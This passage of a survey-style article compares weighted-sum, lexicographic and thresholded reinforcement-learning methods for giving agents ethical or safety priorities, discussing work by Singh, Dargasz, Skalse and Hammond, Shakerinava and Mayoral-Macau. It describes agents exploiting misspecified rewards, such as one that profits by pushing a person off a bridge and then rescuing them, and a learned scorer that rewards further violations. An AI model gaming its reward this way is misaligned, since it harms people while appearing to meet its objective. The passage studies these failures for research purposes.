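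The per-episode agent had a small advantage over the adaptive weight in this test. The advantage was larger in a second test, where each unit of wood beyond the eighth counted as a violation. The per-episode agent committed more than one violation in 10% of episodes, compared with 55% for the adaptive weight, although one training run collapsed.

On a graph of average game reward against average violations, all four methods fell along the same curve. Singh and colleagues argue that this had to happen because the two averages are the coordinates of a value vector, and every point on the outer edge of the achievable set is optimal for some weighted sum. If a method seemed to beat the weighted sums on this graph, that would only mean their weights were badly tuned. To see a difference between the methods, an evaluator has to look at how violations are spread over episodes.

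The objection is weaker for a strict priority. If some policy never commits a violation, the average can be zero, which means no episode contains a violation. In Craftax, the strictest version of each method came close to this, losing five or six points. The objection matters when each episode has a limit on violations, or when some violations are unavoidable and the designer cares how they cluster. An ordinary lexicographic agent doesn't help in these cases, because it also maximises an average.

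The remedy in the experiment is a single reward. If the state includes the number of violations so far, a designer can penalise only the second and later violations, and the existence theorem applies to that penalty. So the experiment is a reason not to add up the original rewards, but it doesn't show that an agent needs more than one reward. Singh and colleagues also limit their claim to harms that good conduct elsewhere cannot undo. For a power or bandwidth budget, they consider the average the right target.

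### When the priority reward describes the wrong goal

Changing the weight cannot fix a priority reward that encourages the wrong behaviour, since a larger weight only makes the agent pursue that behaviour more strictly. Suppose the agent loses 1 unit of priority reward for pushing someone off the bridge and earns 2 for rescuing someone. Ignoring discounting, it gains 1 unit each time it pushes someone in and rescues them, and this gain is multiplied by the weight. A penalty for every step that someone spends in the water would remove this incentive.

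Singh and colleagues produced a similar error by accident. They trained a small neural network to imitate their own scoring rule from example episodes, but for one dilemma, no example contained more than one violation. At the same game reward, the network scored an episode with one violation at −26.2 and an episode with three at −21.9, so an agent that had already broken the rule once would have had a reason to break it twice more.

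Dargasz raises two objections besides faulty numbers. First, assigning numbers to outcomes commits the designer to consequentialism, the view that only consequences make actions right or wrong, and philosophers dispute whether every moral theory can take this form. Second, the agent settles moral conflicts by comparing expected rewards, without anyone having decided how those conflicts should be settled. If one person is drowning and another blocks the bridge, a rise in the risk of drowning from 10% to 11% per step could reverse the agent's choice, though few people would find the change morally significant.

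Dargasz's alternative is an agent that reasons from facts to duties, such as a duty to rescue anyone in the water and a duty not to push anyone who is on the bridge. A moral judge, in this case a program, corrects the agent case by case and teaches it which duty comes first. In 1,000 test runs, this agent delivered every package and made a rescue in all 631 runs where someone ended up in the water. It also pushed someone off the bridge 44 times, because the judge had taught it to put rescues first.

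The agent trained on the weighted sum did better in the same environment. It delivered every package, made a rescue in all 874 runs where someone fell in, and pushed nobody. It had learned that a drowning person would survive one more step, so it let the bridge clear before attempting a rescue. More people fell in during its runs because delivery ends a run, and it waited at the dangerous spot before delivering.

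Dargasz regards this as overfitting, since a real robot wouldn't know how long a person can stay afloat. The concern is fair, but training with varied drowning times would address it. Ethical Embedding can handle such randomness, though Dargasz thinks otherwise, because the existence theorem covers any finite MDP. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues have also applied their method to a car among pedestrians who move at random.

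Ignoring probabilities also has a drawback. In a version where a person in the water had a 30% chance of drowning at each step, the reason-based agent began every run facing both duties at once. It rushed across each time, saving 413 people in 1,000 runs but pushing 450 into the water. Dargasz acknowledges this limitation.

The reason-based agent still learns from rewards how to carry out its duties, and the reward for any duty can misdescribe the goal. The judge expected the agent to go first to whoever had fallen in first, but it went to the nearest person because its reward was for getting everyone out quickly.

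Ghasemi and Crowley raise a different objection in *Toward Virtuous Reinforcement Learning*. They argue that a single number hides trade-offs between values and encourages the agent to exploit the measure, and that different moral theories have no common scale. They instead want the agent to have a stable disposition, such as honesty, and propose to test whether it persists when the agent's incentives are reversed or its partners are swapped. This is a good test for any ethical agent, including one trained on a weighted sum, whose behaviour may well change when its task reward does.

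One method they discuss keeps an agent close to a template of virtuous behaviour. The agent maximises its average reward minus λ times the mean squared difference between its action probabilities and the template's. This is still a weighted sum, and no finite λ rules out small violations, as with the squared penalty for crossing a line. If the template is always honest and lying gains 1 unit of reward, the agent still lies 5% of the time at λ = 10. Ghasemi and Crowley ask whether any method can avoid reducing ethical guidance to one number. They suggest that if none can, this may be a structural limit of reinforcement learning.

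### Lexicographic reinforcement learning

An agent can also learn to follow a strict priority without a fixed weight. Skalse, Hammond and colleagues present two kinds of algorithm for this in *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*.

The *value-based* kind extends Q-learning. The agent keeps a separate estimate of each action's priority value and task value, and chooses as follows, where τ is a small positive *tolerance*:

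1. Keep the actions whose estimated priority value is within τ of the highest.
2. Among these, keep the actions whose estimated task value is within τ of the highest.
3. Pick one of the remaining actions at random.

The agent occasionally takes a random action instead, to explore. After each step it updates both estimates as in Q-learning, using the value of the best next action. For the task estimate, it chooses the best only from actions that pass the first test. The task estimate therefore excludes rewards that the agent could get only by neglecting the priority.

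The tolerance keeps small errors in the estimates from breaking ties that the task should decide, but too large a tolerance is harmful. If the agent in the Public Civility Game chose between its three policies in a single step, a tolerance of 3 on the priority would keep both Ethical, with a priority value of 2.4, and Regimented, with 0. The agent would then choose Regimented if its lead of 1.68 on the task exceeded the task tolerance. If the task tolerance were also 3, the agent would pick one of the two at random.

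Skalse, Hammond and colleagues prove that the value-based algorithm converges to a lexicographically optimal policy under five conditions. The MDP must be finite, and the rewards must be bounded. Either every discount factor must be below 1, or every policy must eventually reach an end state. The learning rates must shrink at a suitable pace while the agent keeps trying every action in every state. Finally, τ must be smaller than the smallest difference between the values of any two actions in the same state.

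The last condition makes sense if it refers to the smallest *nonzero* difference. If zero counts, no positive tolerance is small enough once two actions tie on the priority, and without ties the task reward never affects the choice of action. The paper acknowledges that a designer usually can't know the smallest nonzero difference in advance, so it also gives a guarantee for any tolerance. With two rewards, the final policy's priority value is at most τ/(1 − γ) below the best possible. For τ = 0.01, that is 0.033 at a discount factor of 0.7 and 1 at a discount factor of 0.99.

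Separating the objectives doesn't make rare harm easier to detect, and choosing a tolerance is in some ways like choosing a weight. To avoid the warehouse shortcut that causes a collision once in a million trips, an agent that uses a weighted sum needs a weight above 1,000,000. A lexicographic agent needs a tolerance below one millionth, and estimates accurate enough to use it. With a larger tolerance, it treats the shortcut as equally safe and takes it to do better on the task.

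The *policy-based* kind trains a neural network that chooses actions directly. It first improves the priority value, then improves the task value while keeping the priority value within a small tolerance of the level it reached. This is a limit constraint whose limit the agent finds for itself. A multiplier λ rises whenever the priority value drops below that limit. To save time, the algorithm makes both improvements at once, with a larger step size a for the priority and a smaller step size b for the task.

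Each update then follows a weighted sum, in which the priority has the coefficient a + λb and the task has b. The priority weight is in effect

a/b + λ.

The theory requires b to shrink faster than a, so this weight grows without limit during training and eventually passes any finite threshold. The designer therefore doesn't have to know w*. The tolerance also shrinks to zero.

This method builds on a single-reward algorithm. Skalse, Hammond and colleagues prove that if that algorithm finds a local or global optimum for one reward, the lexicographic version finds a local or global lexicographic optimum, respectively, up to an error that depends on what the network can represent. Neither kind of algorithm keeps the agent safe while it is learning.

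They tested both kinds in three environments, with ten runs each, against algorithms for constrained problems:

- In CartSafe, an agent balances a pole on a cart that should stay inside a safe region. All the lexicographic agents learned to be quite safe. The value-based one earned the most reward of any safe agent.
- In GridNav, an agent crosses a grid with unsafe squares and moves in a random direction one time in ten. The value-based agent was the safest but earned no reward at all. The policy-based agents earned the most, and were about as safe as most of the others.
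- In Intersection, a car crosses dense traffic. Every algorithm caused about as many collisions as an agent acting at random, though all of them improved at reaching the destination.

The GridNav result resembles the lexicographic Pac-Man that never left its starting position. A designer who is unhappy with either result probably wanted a limit. Skalse, Hammond and colleagues describe the Intersection result as failing gracefully, because the agents still made progress on the second objective. But when the first objective is safety, a designer might prefer that a car that can't learn to avoid collisions stay out of the intersection.

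None of these tests included a weighted sum with a carefully chosen weight, so they don't show that lexicographic learning would outperform one. They do support using lexicographic learning when nobody knows what level of safety is attainable, since a constrained algorithm needs a limit to be set in advance.

### Thresholds and their failures

An older method combines an order of objectives with limits. *Thresholded lexicographic Q-learning* replaces each estimated priority value Q(s, a) with

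min(τ, Q(s, a)),

where τ is now the level that the designer considers good enough. All actions that reach this level tie, and the task value decides between them.

This method can fail because the agent compares priority values with the level afresh in every state. Suppose an agent can finish a safety check, which earns 10 units of priority reward and ends the episode, or put it off for one step and earn 1 unit of task reward. The discount factor is 0.9 and the level is 5. Finishing now has a priority value of 10. Waiting has a priority value of 9, because the agent could still finish at the next step. Both exceed 5, so the agent waits to earn the task reward. It faces the same choice at every later step, so it never finishes the check and its actual priority value is zero.

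In *Thresholded Lexicographic Ordered Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning* (2024), Tercan and Prabhu attribute the problem of agents getting stuck to this kind of optimism, in which the agent expects to behave optimally after each action. When they tried to fix this by having the agent learn from its actual behaviour, its policy oscillated constantly. The safety check shows how this can happen. If the agent always waits, it learns that waiting is worth zero for the priority, so it switches to finishing. Once it always finishes, waiting a single step looks acceptable again, so it switches back. They also describe two variants that work.

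An agent that counted its steps could do better than either habit by waiting six times and finishing on the seventh step, which would still give a priority value of 5.31. The level applies to the whole episode, so the agent needs to remember how much of its slack it has used. This problem does not arise for a priority that the agent should maximise, because a level of 10 or more makes finishing strictly better than waiting.

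*Urban Driving with Multi-Objective Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) applies the method to cars. It warns that the method suits only problems that tolerate small local imperfections, and advises designers to keep this in mind when they write the rewards. According to *LPPG-RL*, existing lexicographic methods either work only with discrete problems or need someone to tune thresholds using prior knowledge. Weights are usually criticised for much the same reason, that they need tuning. *LPPG-RL* projects the policy gradient instead.

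### Which preferences call for ordered rewards?

Shakerinava and colleagues approach the question from preferences instead of algorithms. They start from a classic theorem by von Neumann and Morgenstern, who showed that a person's choices between gambles maximise the average of a single number if they satisfy four axioms. One is continuity, which a strict priority can violate because no gain on the task makes up for even a slight loss on the priority. The other three are:

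- *Completeness*: the person can compare any two gambles.
- *Transitivity*: if p is at least as good as q, and q as r, then p is at least as good as r.
- *Independence*: mixing two gambles with the same third gamble, in the same proportion, doesn't change their order.

In 1954, Hausner showed that someone who satisfies these three but not continuity maximises a list of numbers in lexicographic order. The theorem doesn't fix the length of the list. Shakerinava and colleagues add an axiom, *Safety First*, under which some outcome is so bad that any chance of it, however small, makes a gamble worse than every safe one. If continuity still holds among the safe outcomes, two numbers are enough. The first is the probability of staying safe, and the second ranks gambles that are equally safe.

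They extend this to sequences of events by assuming that the past doesn't affect preferences about the future. The resulting rewards differ from the usual R_0 and R_e in two ways. The task reward for a step counts only if the run stays safe afterwards, so 10 units earned before a 20% risk of disaster are worth 8. The agent also does not discount safety, so a disaster fifty steps away counts as much as an immediate one. A designer with these preferences would not need the very large weights that discounting requires when harm comes late.

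Shakerinava and colleagues prove that a finite lexicographic MDP, like an ordinary one, always has a deterministic policy that is optimal from every starting state, and that an agent can find it by taking the best action in each state according to the ordered values. The theorem assumes a discount factor below 1 for every objective, which excludes their undiscounted safety objective. The conclusion still holds for that objective in a finite MDP, because a policy that always takes an action with the highest chance of lasting safety attains that chance.

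Constrained MDPs lose these properties because they violate independence as well as continuity. Suppose the limit on risk is 5%. Plan p has a risk of 4% and earns 1 unit, while plan q has a risk of 6% and earns 10. The limit rules out q, so p is better. If each plan is mixed half and half with staying at home, which is safe and earns nothing, the risks fall to 2% and 3%. Both mixtures then meet the limit, and the mixture with q is better. This reversal is also why the best policy under a limit can depend on where the agent is likely to start.

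These axioms describe preferences that hold in every environment, which no single weight can reproduce. Shakerinava and colleagues concede that a simpler scalar reward may be sufficient in a known, fixed environment, and the existence theorem gives the conditions under which it is. They also concede that objectives people would never trade off may be uncommon in practice.

### The case for a single reward

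A single reward lets the designer use any ordinary learning algorithm and any later improvements to it. The ordered methods need their own algorithms, each with tolerances, limits or step sizes to set.

Mayoral-Macau adds that the person who trains an agent is often not the person responsible for the environment. For example, a city might publish a simulator in which companies train their delivery robots. If the simulator returned two rewards, each company would have to choose a suitable algorithm and put the rewards in the right order, and a careless company could ignore one of them. If the simulator instead combined them into a single reward with a sufficient weight, every company that maximised this reward would get a robot that respects the city's priority. Mayoral-Macau calls such environments non-manipulable.

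That word promises too much. A company could add a bonus of its own for fast deliveries, which would raise the threshold. Even a company that leaves the reward alone chooses its own discount factor γ. In the civility game, using the bin delays the agent's arrival by one step and earns 10 units of praise, so at a general discount factor the threshold is

w* = (21 − 20γ)/10.

This gives 0.30 at a discount factor of 0.9, 0.70 at 0.7 and 1.1 at 0.5. A weight of 0.71 therefore works at 0.9 and 0.7, but an agent with a discount factor of 0.5 walks past the bin. The designer has to choose a weight that works for the lowest discount factor anyone is likely to use. If no one goes below 0.5, a weight a little above 1.1 is enough. Learners that add an entropy reward need a still larger weight, and even then they respect the priority only approximately.

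Designers can also combine the two approaches, as in Mayoral-Macau's search for a weight, where the reference agents learn lexicographically. Only the designer has to handle the objectives separately, since anyone who trains an agent in the finished environment can use a standard algorithm.
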